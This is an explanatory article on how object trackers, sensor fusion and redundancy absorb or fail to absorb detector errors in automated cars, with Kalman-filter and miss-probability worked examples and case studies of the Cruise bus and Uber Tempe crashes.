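# When Tracking, Sensor Fusion and Redundancy Mask the Errors of Machine-Learning Components

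## What it means for a perception error to be masked

In safety-critical engineering, an error is masked when a later or parallel part of a machine absorbs one component's wrong output, so that the machine behaves as it would have without the error. Designers of fault-tolerant computers worked out the theory of masking in the 1960s, and it now has a new use in machines that rely on machine learning. A learned component acquires its task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Even a good one routinely makes mistakes, but most of them do not affect what the machine does.

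Most of the evidence comes from automated driving. An automated car's perception software relies on object detectors to determine what is on the road. Engineers train these detectors on labelled images or laser scans to mark cars, cyclists and pedestrians in new ones. The detectors miss some objects and report others that do not exist, but the car usually still drives correctly because other parts of the system compensate for these errors. The car's safety therefore depends on the detector's error rate, on which errors the rest of the system compensates for, and on when it stops doing so.

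### From sensor to brakes

The chain starts with the sensors. Cameras record images, radar measures distance and speed from radio echoes, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. A frame is one sensor reading together with a component's output for it. A lidar may deliver ten frames a second and a camera thirty.

The learned detector takes a frame and returns a set of boxes, each marking one object and giving its class. It commonly processes each frame separately. The tracker links boxes from successive frames into tracks. A track is a running estimate of one object's position and motion, which the tracker uses to predict where the object will be a moment later. Fusion combines the evidence of several sensors, either before or after detection. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes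 and Eckstein, 2021) describes the result as a world model, which typically contains a list of the road users around the vehicle. The planner uses this list to forecast what the other road users will do and to choose a path and a speed. Actuation turns that choice into braking, steering and acceleration.

Some designs merge these stages. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) describes end-to-end networks, which map camera images directly to a steering angle and an acceleration. Such a network need not produce an object list, so an observer cannot easily identify a wrong intermediate output that later processing absorbed. The term "masking" therefore fits modular designs best.

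The errors that matter most in the object list are misses and ghosts. A miss is a real object that the system fails to report (a false negative), and a ghost is a reported object that does not exist (a false positive). The system can also get an object's distance or speed wrong. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), which links perception errors to collisions, sorts all these errors by whether they overstate the danger, as a ghost does, or understate it, as a miss does. Reporting a car as farther away than it is also understates the danger.

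Suppose an automated car is approaching a car stopped in its lane, and its detector fails to report the stopped car. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) built a safety argument around this situation in *The missing link*. Even in this very simple case, it is far from obvious whether the miss matters.

### Fault, error, failure and hazard

Dependability engineering, the study of when people can justifiably trust a system, distinguishes between "fault", "error" and "failure", terms that people use more or less interchangeably in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal or external state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or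 supposed cause of an error.

The definitions apply at each level, because every component is itself a system and its failure is a fault in the larger system around it. Suppose that the stopped car has an odd shape and that the detector's training data held nothing like it. The gap in what the detector learned is the fault, and it lies dormant until such a car comes into view. Then the detector's computation goes wrong, which is the error. The detector fails when it outputs a list of boxes without the car. For the vehicle, the missing box is only a fault that enters the tracker from outside, and the vehicle fails only if it does not brake as it should.

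Many errors never cause a failure, and Avizienis and colleagues give two reasons. First, the system's structure may include redundancy that keeps an error from spreading. Designers add some of this redundancy on purpose, and some arises unintentionally, since a system with none is hard to build. A tracker has some of both. Engineers need it to estimate speed and predict motion, and its tolerance for a missing box is a by-product. Second, as the system runs, the service may never need the part of the state that holds the error, or new data may overwrite the error before it is used.

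Machine-learning engineers and dependability engineers use "error" differently. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, point out that the former measure it against a reference value, such as the true position of a car, and the latter against what the system must deliver. A learned output can therefore be inaccurate but safe, or accurate but dangerous. For example, a lane-keeping function may precisely locate a lane marking even though road workers have removed that marking and the lane now runs elsewhere. Standards in this area are still being developed. In ISO/PAS 8800, its document on AI safety in road vehicles, ISO (2024) lists "output insufficiencies" of AI elements alongside systematic errors and random hardware errors. A planned ISO companion on definitions had only reached the start of drafting in October 2026. Here, "perception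 error" has the machine-learning sense of an output that differs from what is really on the road.

The term "hazard" comes from safety engineering. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines it as a system state that, together with a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions, will lead to an accident. An automated car that is approaching a stopped car too fast to brake in time is in a hazardous state, even if the other driver then pulls away. The definition separates the system's contribution to an accident from that of its surroundings, which is important for masking.

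### Masked errors and their neighbours

A perception error is masked if it would have changed what the vehicle does, but another part of the system makes the vehicle behave as it would have on a correct output. For example, while a vehicle is braking for a stopped car, the detector may miss the car for one frame. The tracker continues the car's track using predicted motion alone (called coasting), and the brakes stay on. Or the camera's detector may miss the car while the radar still reports it, and fusion keeps the car in the object list.

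Other authors define masking differently. Avizienis and colleagues reserve "fault masking" for redundancy that compensates all the time, whether or not anything has detected an error. Oboril and colleagues use the term more broadly, for factors that come from other components or from the traffic situation. Their model multiplies the rate of perception errors by the share of driving time in which traffic makes such an error dangerous. For misses at 100 to 130 km/h, that share was 17.6 percent in drone recordings of German highways. The remaining 82.4 percent reflects how people drive on those highways, not how well trackers or fusion work. Oboril and colleagues caution that an automated car may drive differently from the people in the recordings and so meet dangerous situations more or less often. Traffic makes sense as part of a collision estimate, but including it makes it harder to judge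 whether a system absorbs its own errors.

Harmless errors are the ones most often mistaken for masked errors. An error is harmless when the correct output would have led to the same driving, so no tracker had to correct it. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, gives the examples of an object a mile away and an object 50 metres off the side of the road. A missed car ahead that is pulling away and a ghost in a neighbouring lane are also harmless. An error can even strengthen the planner's preference for the right choice. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, a 2023 paper on judging perception by its effect on planning, describes a car that must either brake hard for a traffic cone or drive on. Driving on has a one-in-three chance of missing the cone, and braking is still the better choice. The faulty perception makes a collision look almost certain, so the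 planner prefers braking by a larger margin than it would with correct perception.

A perception error is masked, rather than harmless, if it would affect the vehicle's braking without the tracker and the other sensors. Distance from the vehicle is a poor substitute for this test. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) points out that whether a position or speed error is safe depends on the situation, so no universal threshold exists. Common detector metrics are also inadequate. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) presents sets of perception errors that score highly on these metrics and still make the vehicle break driving rules. These errors were found by deliberate search, so they are evidence that dangerous errors can occur despite a good score, but not of how often they do.

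Unlike a masked error, a detected error changes how the vehicle behaves. The 2021 monitoring paper proposes a simplified monitor that runs beside the main perception software and uses sensor and plausibility checks to find critical errors in position and speed. If such a monitor finds a solid object that is missing from the object list, the vehicle can slow down. This keeps everyone safe but reduces the vehicle's service. The protection is also partial, because a monitor simpler than the software it watches can catch only some of that software's errors. Any detection mechanism can also raise false alarms.

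An error can be both masked and detected. The tracker may carry the stopped car through a missing frame while another program logs the miss, and the error is still masked because the vehicle drives exactly as before. Avizienis and colleagues recommend combining the two, because masking alone can conceal a gradual and eventually fatal loss of redundancy. For example, a car whose radar has failed drives just as well as before for as long as the camera and lidar suffice, so without detection nobody learns of the failure until the camera fails too.

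Sometimes an error makes the vehicle misbehave and only luck prevents a collision. The automated car fails to brake for a stopped car, whose driver moves off a second later, or it brakes hard for a ghost on an empty road. Oboril and colleagues calculate that at 130 km/h a ghost that causes full braking for one second leads to a severe collision only if the car behind follows at less than 20 metres, a distance that depends on its driver. Weast argues that ghosts will not cause crashes so long as other drivers keep a safe distance, but the same article observes that human drivers often follow too closely. In Thomas's terms, the hard braking is a hazard whether or not a collision follows, and a record without collisions may contain many such events.

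### Has a sensor failed if it sees an object in 59 of 60 frames?

Weast, writing for the chipmaker Intel, argues that a sensing failure matters only if it could lead to a safety incident such as a crash. He was addressing an industry that ranks detection algorithms on leaderboards. To judge which failures matter, he uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model that sets minimum safe distances and the response a vehicle must make when it comes closer than that. On his account, a miss should count as a sensing failure only if it keeps the vehicle from making the required response.

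If the detector misses the stopped car in the sixtieth frame, several outcomes are possible. If the car is still too far away to require braking, the miss is harmless. If braking is due and the tracker keeps it steady, the tracker has masked the miss. If a monitor detects a conflict and slows the vehicle early, the system has detected the error. If the vehicle releases the brakes and the stopped car happens to drive away, the vehicle has failed but avoided a collision by luck. In all four cases the detector failed in that frame, provided that its specification requires it to report every car. Whether there was a failure therefore depends on whether the question is about the detector or the vehicle.

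Weast's rule works well for judging the vehicle, because a miss that could have led to a crash counts even when no crash follows. It is less useful for grading the detector, because it puts harmless and masked misses in the same category. If a team replaces the tracker with one that drops missing objects sooner, some misses that did not count before will now count, although the detector has not changed. An engineer who had classed them all as "not a failure" would have no way to predict this. The ratio of 59 to 60 also leaves out the order of the misses. A detector that loses the stopped car in one isolated frame each second can end a drive with the same ratio as one that loses it for a single long stretch, but a tracker handles these two patterns very differently.

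### Why a hazard analysis has to take a position

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the states and behaviours of a system that could lead to harm, and for their possible causes. Smith and colleagues call it the key starting point for safety assurance, and engineers usually begin it at the level of the whole system. In the form that Salay and colleagues describe, analysts look for a driving scenario, a hazardous behaviour by the automated vehicle and a reaction by other road users that together produce a crash, and then work out which sequences of perception errors could cause that behaviour. For the stopped car, the hazardous behaviour is an interruption of braking that lasts long enough to make the collision unavoidable. One missed frame will normally not cause it. Treating every miss as dangerous would require near-perfect detection in every frame, which the component cannot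 deliver. Leaving misses out because they usually vanish would make the vehicle's safety depend on a tracker or a second sensor whose limits nobody has examined. The remaining option is to grant masking credit, meaning a lower estimate of the risk, or a looser requirement on the detector, in return for the errors that the analysts expect the rest of the system to absorb. That expectation needs its own evidence, because it depends on the tracker, the other sensors and the way misses follow one another.

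## How object tracking absorbs brief detection errors

The tracker is the first stage after the detector to compare each frame with earlier ones. A detector that processes each frame separately can report a car, lose it and report it again within a fifth of a second, though real cars do not vanish and reappear. A tracker is built on the assumption that objects persist and move smoothly, so it can absorb errors that break this assumption for a frame or two. It does not correct errors that fit the assumption, such as a car reported two metres too far away in every frame.

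### One cycle of a tracker

Most trackers for automated driving work from the detector's finished boxes, a pattern that engineers call tracking by detection. Bewley, Ge and colleagues (2016), in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*, stripped the pattern down to a few classical parts. Their tracker, SORT, became the model for a whole family, and a survey of attacks, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), still describes the typical driving system in these terms. The tracker repeats five steps for every frame:

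1. **Predict.** The tracker moves each existing track forward to the time of the new frame, usually on the assumption that the object keeps its speed and direction.
2. **Match.** It compares every new box with every predicted box and looks for the best overall pairing. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area (or volume) that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The Hungarian algorithm, a method from 1955, finds the best pairing, and the tracker then rejects pairs that overlap too little.
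3. **Update.** Each matched box corrects its track. A track without a match coasts on its predicted position.
4. **Start.** Each unmatched box starts a new, provisional track.
5. **Delete.** The tracker drops tracks that have gone unmatched for too long.

A tracker can add errors as well as remove them, depending on the overlap threshold in its matching step. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *3D Multi-Object Tracking*, applied the cycle to three-dimensional lidar boxes and varied its settings on KITTI, a set of recorded drives with ten lidar frames a second. The test drives contained about 8,400 labelled cars, counting each car once per frame. With the same detector output, the tracker missed 788 of them when the minimum overlap was 0.01 and 1,322 when it was 0.25. The stricter tracker rejected boxes slightly off the predicted position, so some real detections were no longer matched to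 their own tracks. A loose threshold can instead match a track to a neighbouring car's box. That risk is small in three dimensions, where two cars cannot occupy the same space, and larger in a camera image, where one car often hides part of another.

### The Kalman filter in one dimension

Most trackers use the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960, for the predict and update steps. It averages the prediction and the detection, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain.

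Take the stopped car from the previous section and consider only its distance ahead. The filter stores an estimate of the distance, $x$, in metres, and the variance of that estimate, $P$, in square metres. The square root of $P$ is roughly the typical error. For simplicity, treat the speed as known. The prediction is

$$x^- = x + v\,\Delta t, \qquad P^- = P + Q$$

Here $v$ is the rate at which the distance changes (negative when the gap is closing) and $\Delta t$ is the time between frames. $Q$ is extra variance for whatever the motion model leaves out, such as unexpected braking. The raised minus sign marks values from before the new detection. When a detection arrives, the update is

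$$K = \frac{P^-}{P^- + R}, \qquad x = x^- + K\,(z - x^-), \qquad P = (1-K)\,P^-$$

where $z$ is the distance that the detector reports and $R$ is the variance of the detector's error. $K$, the gain, lies between 0 and 1. It is the fraction of the disagreement between detection and prediction that goes into the new estimate.

Suppose the vehicle closes on the stopped car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and its lidar delivers ten frames a second. The last estimate was 50 metres with $P = 0.16$, $Q$ is 0.09, and the detector is typically off by half a metre, so $R = 0.25$. The prediction is $50 - 20 \times 0.1 = 48$ metres, with $P^- = 0.25$. The detector measures 48.6 metres. The gain is $0.25/0.50 = 0.5$, so the new estimate is $48 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 48.3$ metres and $P$ falls to 0.125. The typical error is now about 35 centimetres, compared with 50 centimetres for either the prediction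 or the detection alone.

Now suppose the detector misses the car in the next frame. The tracker skips the update and keeps the prediction, 46.3 metres, while the variance rises from 0.125 to 0.215. The car stays in the object list and the vehicle keeps braking. If the detector reports the car again one frame later, the gain is about 0.55. After five missed frames it would be about 0.73, because the prediction would be less certain and the tracker would give the detection more weight.

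The same averaging reduces the effect of a single wrong position. With a gain fixed at 0.5, a box 2 metres too far away shifts the estimate by 1 metre, and correct boxes in the next two frames cut the error to 50 and then 25 centimetres.

Real trackers also have to estimate speed, usually from successive positions, so $x$ becomes a list of numbers and the variances become matrices. Smoothing does the most harm to the speed estimate, because the filter damps real changes as well as false ones. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *MCTrack*, illustrate this with two vehicles travelling at 100 km/h, 100 metres apart. The one in front brakes hard to 60 km/h. If the tracked speed lags, the automated vehicle behind keeps its speed and the gap shrinks, by 11 metres for every second the lag continues after the lead vehicle has reached 60 km/h. They also compared ways of estimating speed on nuScenes,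 a driving dataset with labels only twice a second. Fitting a line through the last three positions gave the smoothest speed but the longest delay, 4.35 seconds by their measure. Taking the difference between the last two positions gave a rougher speed and a delay of 3.76 seconds. The Kalman filter's delay was almost as short, at 3.78 seconds, and it had the smallest average speed error, so a well-tuned filter can smooth the speed without adding much delay.

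### Confirmation suppresses ghosts and delays real objects

A false detection, or ghost, starts a provisional track just as a real object does. Trackers usually guard against ghosts with an M-of-N rule, confirming a track and treating the object as real only after the detector has reported it in M out of N successive frames. A ghost that appears in only one frame is therefore not confirmed.

M is usually small. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (2017), which extends SORT, treats a track as tentative for its first three frames. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) gives three to five as an example. Weng and colleagues settled on three in a row.

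The cost is distance. If the first detection counts, the confirmation comes M − 1 frames later, and in that time a vehicle with speed $v$ and $f$ frames a second travels

$$d = \frac{v\,(M-1)}{f}$$

At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) and ten frames a second, a car travels 2.8 metres between the first detection and confirmation under a rule of three detections, and 5.6 metres under a rule of five. At 130 km/h the figures are 7.2 and 14.4 metres. If the planner waits for confirmation before it brakes, this distance adds to the stopping distance. The frame rate matters as much as M does. At the two frames a second of the nuScenes labels, the rule of three delays confirmation by a full second, or 13.9 metres at 50 km/h. An engineer who copies a setting from a benchmark with a different frame rate will therefore get a different delay.

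Missed detections delay the confirmation of a new track. If the detector reports a pedestrian in frames 1 and 2, misses the pedestrian in frame 3, and reports the pedestrian again from frame 4 on, a rule requiring three detections in five frames confirms the track at frame 4. A rule requiring three consecutive detections confirms it at frame 6, or 0.2 seconds later at 10 frames per second. The looser rule is faster for real objects that are detected intermittently, but also for intermittent false detections.

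Weng and colleagues measured both sides of the trade on the KITTI drives, along with the effect of deleting tracks earlier or later:

| Matches required for confirmation | Unmatched frames before deletion | Ghosts | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 797 | 693 |
| 3 | 2 | 365 | 788 |
| 5 | 2 | 278 | 988 |
| 3 | 1 | 380 | 964 |
| 3 | 3 | 503 | 775 |

Raising the number of matches required to confirm a track from one to three removed 432 ghosts and added 95 misses. Raising it from three to five removed only 87 more ghosts and added 200 misses. Weng and colleagues chose three because it gave the best tracking scores. The main score counts ghosts and misses equally, whatever the object and wherever it is. That is reasonable for comparing trackers but a poor basis for setting a vehicle's confirmation rule, because a late track for a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars is far more dangerous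 than a ghost on the far pavement.

A tracker can confirm tracks by accumulated detection confidence instead of by counting frames. The baseline tracker in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which introduced the Waymo Open Dataset, keeps a running score for each track. It adds the detector's confidence to the score when a detection matches the track, subtracts 0.3 for each frame without a match, and keeps the score between 0 and 3. A track at the maximum score therefore takes ten unmatched frames to fall to zero, while a track with a single detection of confidence 0.5 takes two.

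### Coasting bridges gaps and keeps stale objects

The deletion rule sets how many consecutive misses the tracker can absorb. As the table shows, allowing two unmatched frames instead of one cut the misses from 964 to 788. Allowing a third removed only 13 more misses and added 138 ghosts, because the tracker took longer to delete the tracks of cars that had left the scene.

Published trackers differ widely in how long they keep a track without a detection. Bewley and colleagues had SORT delete a track after one missed frame because constant speed predicts real motion poorly, early deletion saves computation, and recognising returning objects was outside their aim. With that setting, a single miss ends the stopped car's track, and the car has to pass through probation again as a new object with an initial speed estimate of zero. The simple tracker in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial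 Perception Errors* waits one second before deleting a track. A hazard analysis that relies on a tracker therefore has to include the number of frames the tracker coasts in its argument.

Even a long coasting time may not fill a gap in the object list. *Immortal Tracker* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied identity switches, in which a tracker gives a known object a new identity. On the Waymo validation drives, an earlier tracker made 2,891 such switches for vehicles, 2,890 of them because it had deleted the track too early. Immortal Tracker never deletes a track, and it made only 114. In one case it kept a vehicle's track through 13 missing frames, or 1.3 seconds. Yet it missed 33.4 percent of vehicles, compared with 33.5 percent for an otherwise similar tracker with early deletion. By design, it outputs only tracks with a match in the current frame, so that coasting tracks cannot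 count as ghosts. A planner that received this output would still lose the stopped car for 1.3 seconds, though it would usefully get the car back with its identity and motion history intact.

If the tracker reports coasting tracks, their positions become outdated. Suppose a car ahead begins to brake at 3 metres per second squared just as the detector loses it. A tracker that assumes constant speed places the car too far ahead, and the error equals half the deceleration times the square of the elapsed time. That is 6 centimetres after two missing frames at ten frames a second, 1.5 metres after one second and 13.5 metres after three. The error is dangerous because the tracker always reports a braking car as farther away and faster than it is. Bewley and colleagues give position errors from long uncorrected prediction as one reason to delete tracks.

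### Errors that tracking cannot mask

A tracker can bridge missed detections only after the detector has reported the object at least once. *Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car that pulls out of a driveway. If the detector finds it ten frames late, the collision may already have happened. At ten frames a second, a vehicle moving at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres in that time, and confirming the track adds further delay. The paper's method uses the tracker to look for detector errors. It treats a track without a matching detection box as a possible miss, which a trained classifier then accepts or rejects. This finds errors in recorded drives without human labels, but the tracking half of the method cannot find an object that never had a track.

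Steady errors also pass through the tracker. If the detector places the stopped car 2 metres too far away in every frame, the estimate from the filter with a gain of 0.5 is wrong by 1 metre after the first frame, 1.5 after the second and almost 1.9 after the fourth, and the error settles at 2. The filter's stated uncertainty does not reflect this error, because the formula for $P$ does not contain $z$. With the values used above, $P$ settles at a value that corresponds to a typical error of about a third of a metre, whether the detections are right or consistently wrong. Similarly, if the detector classifies a cyclist as a pedestrian in every frame, successive frames agree and the tracker has no conflict to resolve.

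Camera systems are especially prone to steady errors in distance. Wang, Qi and colleagues report that a camera's depth estimates can be off by as much as 10 metres, far enough that a track and its detection no longer overlap when seen from above. Their tracker therefore tries again to match the unmatched tracks and detections in the image plane, where depth matters less. This recovers the track's identity but does not correct the detection's distance.

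Matching a track to a neighbouring object's box also causes errors, because the track takes on that object's position and the filter treats the jump as motion. Wang, Chen and colleagues had one wrong match remaining, in which a run of inaccurate or false detections pulled a track from its original position to another.

Averaging can also produce an error. Weng and colleagues found that detectors sometimes report a car as facing backwards. A filter that averages the correct heading with the reversed one gives a heading somewhere in between. They fixed this by adding a rule that rotates the track's heading by 180 degrees whenever it differs from the detected heading by more than 90 degrees.

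### The Cruise bus collision

In March 2023, the memory that lets a tracker bridge gaps in detection contributed to a collision involving a driverless vehicle from Cruise, a San Francisco robotaxi company. Cruise gave two accounts of the collision and mentioned no missed or false detection in either.

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), filed with the US road-safety regulator, an articulated city bus pulled out of a stop into the car's lane on 23 March. The software at first perceived both sections of the bus. As the bus moved over, its rear section fully hid the front section, and shortly afterwards the bus slowed down. The software kept calculating that the hidden front section was moving forward with the traffic and that the rear section would follow it. The car braked too late and hit the bus. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* reports an impact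 at about 10 mph (16 km/h), minor damage to the car's front fender and no injuries.

Cruise calls this a prediction error and does not name the module responsible, but the mechanism is coasting. The software used expected motion to keep estimating the position of an object it could no longer detect. Unusually, this stale estimate outweighed current observations. The rear of the bus was in plain view and slowing down, but the software had tied its movement to the hidden front section. According to the recall report, the fault occurred only if the bus braked within a few seconds of the front section disappearing from view, which suggests the software dropped its estimate of the hidden section after about that long.

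Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash. It had installed a corrected version on all its vehicles by 25 March and recalled the affected software, which had been running on 300 units. The company argues that the problem was extremely rare, because its cars had driven more than a million driverless miles without another such collision and its simulations rarely reproduced one. The mileage is weaker evidence than it looks, since it includes miles driven before the January release introduced the fault. The simulations of similar encounters are more relevant, but the company ran them on its own software after the crash.

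Tracking can also compound errors instead of absorbing them, as it did in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the software discarded the pedestrian's motion history whenever it changed the object's class, and so repeatedly predicted that the object would stay where it was.

### What learned trackers change

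In the trackers described so far, only the detector is learned. A newer family makes the tracking itself part of the neural network. The network carries a track query for each object, a list of numbers that describes it, from one frame to the next. In each new frame, it processes these track queries together with detection queries, which detect objects that have no track yet. Each track query either detects its object again or fails to, so the network needs no separate matching step. *TAQ-MOTR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends this design.

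Liu and colleagues' tracker still has a deletion rule. It keeps a lost object's query for a set number of missing frames and then deletes it permanently, so an object that comes back later gets a new track and a new identity. While the object is lost, the network may output no box for it, which can leave the same gap in the object list as Immortal Tracker does. Tracks start differently, because a high-confidence result from a detection query becomes a track at once, and Liu and colleagues describe no probation period.

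Joint training also has a weakness because it assigns objects that already have tracks to the track queries, so the detection queries learn only from the few objects that do not. Liu and colleagues note that this leaves the detection part undertrained and that it may miss untracked objects, an error that later tracking cannot repair. They add a second training branch that learns from every object in the frame, and they give the detection queries information about which objects already have tracks. With both changes, their tracker scored highest among trackers of its type on three benchmarks. Two of these consist of dance and sports videos, and none is a driving dataset.

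Learned trackers can also make wrong matches in a new way. In *Calibrating Track-Query Updates at Test Time for Multi-Object Tracking*, Inoue, Sato and colleagues (2026) examined how a query, the tracker's description of an object, changes in the three frames before an identity switch. On dance videos, it changed more than twice as much from frame to frame as the query of a stable track (2.88 against 1.24 on their scale), and more of the change pointed towards other tracked people. The network was mixing a neighbour's features into the object's query before any visible switch, and it carried the error forward because it passes on each updated query. Subtracting part of this drift improved the standard tracking score in all nine of their tests, though by only 0.38 points on average.

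An engineer can inspect and limit a classical tracker's memory through a few settings and a variance in square metres. A track query has no variance to read, so the engineer has to find out by experiment how far a contaminated query has drifted. Classical trackers also remain common in vehicles. Wang, Qi and colleagues judged in 2024 that classical trackers generally performed better than learned ones in driving, and that the learned ones needed more computing power than current vehicles could spare. The 2026 racing system still confirms a track after a set number of corrections and deletes it when too much time has passed since the last one.

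## Brief errors, persistent errors and the arithmetic of consecutive misses

A tracker's deletion rule limits how long a gap it can bridge, so the tracker's protection depends on how often the detector misses an object for longer than that. The miss rate alone is not enough to determine this, because a 5 percent miss rate may consist of brief errors, which last one or a few frames, or of persistent errors, which recur frame after frame because their cause stays in view.

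### Nine misses in a row

Suppose a detector misses a car in 5 percent of frames, and the tracker deletes a track after nine consecutive misses. If the frames are independent, a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next neither more nor less likely. The probability of missing the car in nine given frames is then

$$0.05^9 \approx 2 \times 10^{-12}$$

or about 2 in a trillion. Now suppose that a miss is followed by another miss 80 percent of the time. The first miss still has a probability of 0.05, but each of the next eight has a probability of 0.8:

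$$0.05 \times 0.8^8 \approx 0.0084$$

The second detector has about a 0.8 percent chance of missing nine given consecutive frames, some four billion times higher than the first, although both have the same miss rate. Its average miss lasts five frames, while the first detector's lasts barely more than one. With a car constantly in view and ten frames a second, the second detector would begin a run of nine or more misses about once a minute, and the first about once in 1,700 years.

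### The stopped-car case

Salay and colleagues carried out this kind of calculation for a complete driving situation, the approach to a stopped car. They call each pairing of a driving scenario with the error sequences that would cause a crash in it a hazardous misperception pattern. Its crash probability is a product of three factors:

$$P(\text{scenario}) \times P(\text{error sequence} \mid \text{scenario}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{scenario, error sequence})$$

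Analysts add up the products for all patterns, plus an allowance for hazards that no pattern covers. Only the middle factor in each product depends strongly on the detector, so a team that retrains its detector can keep most of the argument unchanged.

In the example, the vehicle drives at up to 40 km/h and uses PointPillars, a learned lidar detector that runs at ten frames a second. The vehicle brakes gently, at 2.01 metres per second squared, to stop 4 metres behind the stopped car. From top speed, it has to start braking about 35 metres from the car and takes 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames, to stop.

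If the stopped car drops out of the object list, braking stops, and the vehicle has to brake harder later, up to its limit of 2.86 metres per second squared. Salay and colleagues used physics and simulation to find the shortest interruption that makes a collision unavoidable. In the worst case, it lasts 0.48 seconds and begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car, while the vehicle accelerates as hard as it can. During the interruption, the vehicle's speed rises from 7.9 to 9.4 metres per second. It then has 15.5 metres left and needs 15.4 metres to stop under full braking.

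At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds is five frames. The tracker drops a track only after nine consecutive misses, so the detector has to miss the car at least 9 + 5 = 14 times in at most 55 frames. If each frame is an independent trial with miss probability $p$, the binomial distribution gives the probability of this:

$$P(\text{at least 14 misses}) = \sum_{k=14}^{55} \binom{55}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{55-k}$$

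Each term is the probability of exactly $k$ misses, and the binomial coefficient counts the ways to spread them over the 55 frames.

To estimate $p$, Salay and colleagues ran the detector on KITTI frames with a car ahead, all from clear summer days in a small German city. They treated scenes with more than ten objects within 40 metres separately because they expected more misses there. They added a 99 percent confidence margin to each measured rate to allow for the limited number of frames.

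| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Confidence margin | 1.5 points | 6.5 points |
| Miss rate used | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1.15 in 100,000 | 2.06 in 1,000 |
| Upper limit on the share of such scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two probabilities by how common the scenes are gives 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one approach in 10,000. Salay and colleagues assumed that every such error sequence ends in a crash and that the vehicle meets a stopped car every 500 metres. At top speed the vehicle covers 1.11 metres per frame, so 0.22 percent of frames end an approach to a stopped car. The final bound is 1 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.0022 = 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

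The bound looks tiny because it is a probability per frame. An hour at ten frames a second has 36,000 frames, so the bound allows one crash in about 125 hours of driving at top speed, or one in 5,000 kilometres. The actual crash rate may be lower, but the bound does not show that it is low enough for a real vehicle.

### Which premises are cautious and which are not

The assumption that any 14 misses cause a crash is very cautious. The formula counts two separate groups of nine misses as a crash, but Salay and colleagues note that these are harmless because the tracker bridges most of each group. If frames are independent and the miss rate is 6.7 percent, the probability of 14 consecutive misses somewhere in the 55 frames is about 1.4 in a quadrillion. Nearly all of the calculated crash probability of 1.15 in 100,000 therefore comes from scattered misses that the tracker would mask.

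This slack leaves room for some persistence. With the overall miss rate held at 6.7 percent, the probability of a run of 14 misses stays below the bound for ordinary scenes as long as a miss follows another miss less than about 40 percent of the time. At 80 percent, as in the opening example, a run of 14 occurs in about 3 percent of approaches, roughly 3,000 times the bound.

The minimum of 14 misses for a crash assumes that one detection is enough to restore a lost car to the tracker's object list. If the tracker requires three detections in a row, the detector could miss the car nine times, report it twice, miss it once and report it twice more, and the car would still be absent for the last five frames after only ten misses. The binomial probability of at least ten misses in an ordinary scene is about 3.3 in 1,000, nearly 300 times higher than for 14.

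*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports simulations in which the vehicle ahead vanished from perception on a highway. When it vanished for more than 0.4 seconds, collisions followed in 27.3 percent of runs. They happened after the vehicle reappeared, because the controller treated it as newly detected. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. The speeds and the controller differ from the stopped-car case, but the critical gap is again about half a second.

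The confidence margins are meant to be cautious, but one of them rests on little data. Crowded scenes contribute 89 percent of the combined bound, based on three missed frames out of 67. The measured miss rate there was slightly lower than in ordinary scenes, and the margin is large because the sample is small. The margin may still be too small, because Salay and colleagues used a normal approximation, which works poorly with three events. An exact binomial limit for the same data is about 15 percent instead of 11. This raises the probability of at least 14 misses in a crowded scene from 0.2 percent to 3.7 percent and increases the combined bound about 16-fold. Testing more crowded frames would be an easy way to settle this.

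Salay and colleagues also assume that once the detector reports the car, everything else it reports about the car is right. The calculation therefore leaves out cases where the detector reports the car in the wrong lane or at the wrong distance.

### One car in a thousand

The most important assumption is that errors are independent between frames. Salay and colleagues concede that this suits only "typical" cars. If the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss that car in all later frames too. Their template can handle this because it allows a different formula for each perception condition. For example, they treat errors in rain as independent, but note that the problem persists in every frame when a car's surface reflects laser light badly. Their worked example uses the independent formula throughout, and they leave separate formulas for typical and unusual cars to future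 work.

The consequence takes one line to work out. Let $q$ be the fraction of stopped cars that the detector always misses, and let $B$ be the binomial probability for the rest. Then

$$P(\text{at least 14 misses}) = q + (1-q)\,B \;\geq\; q$$

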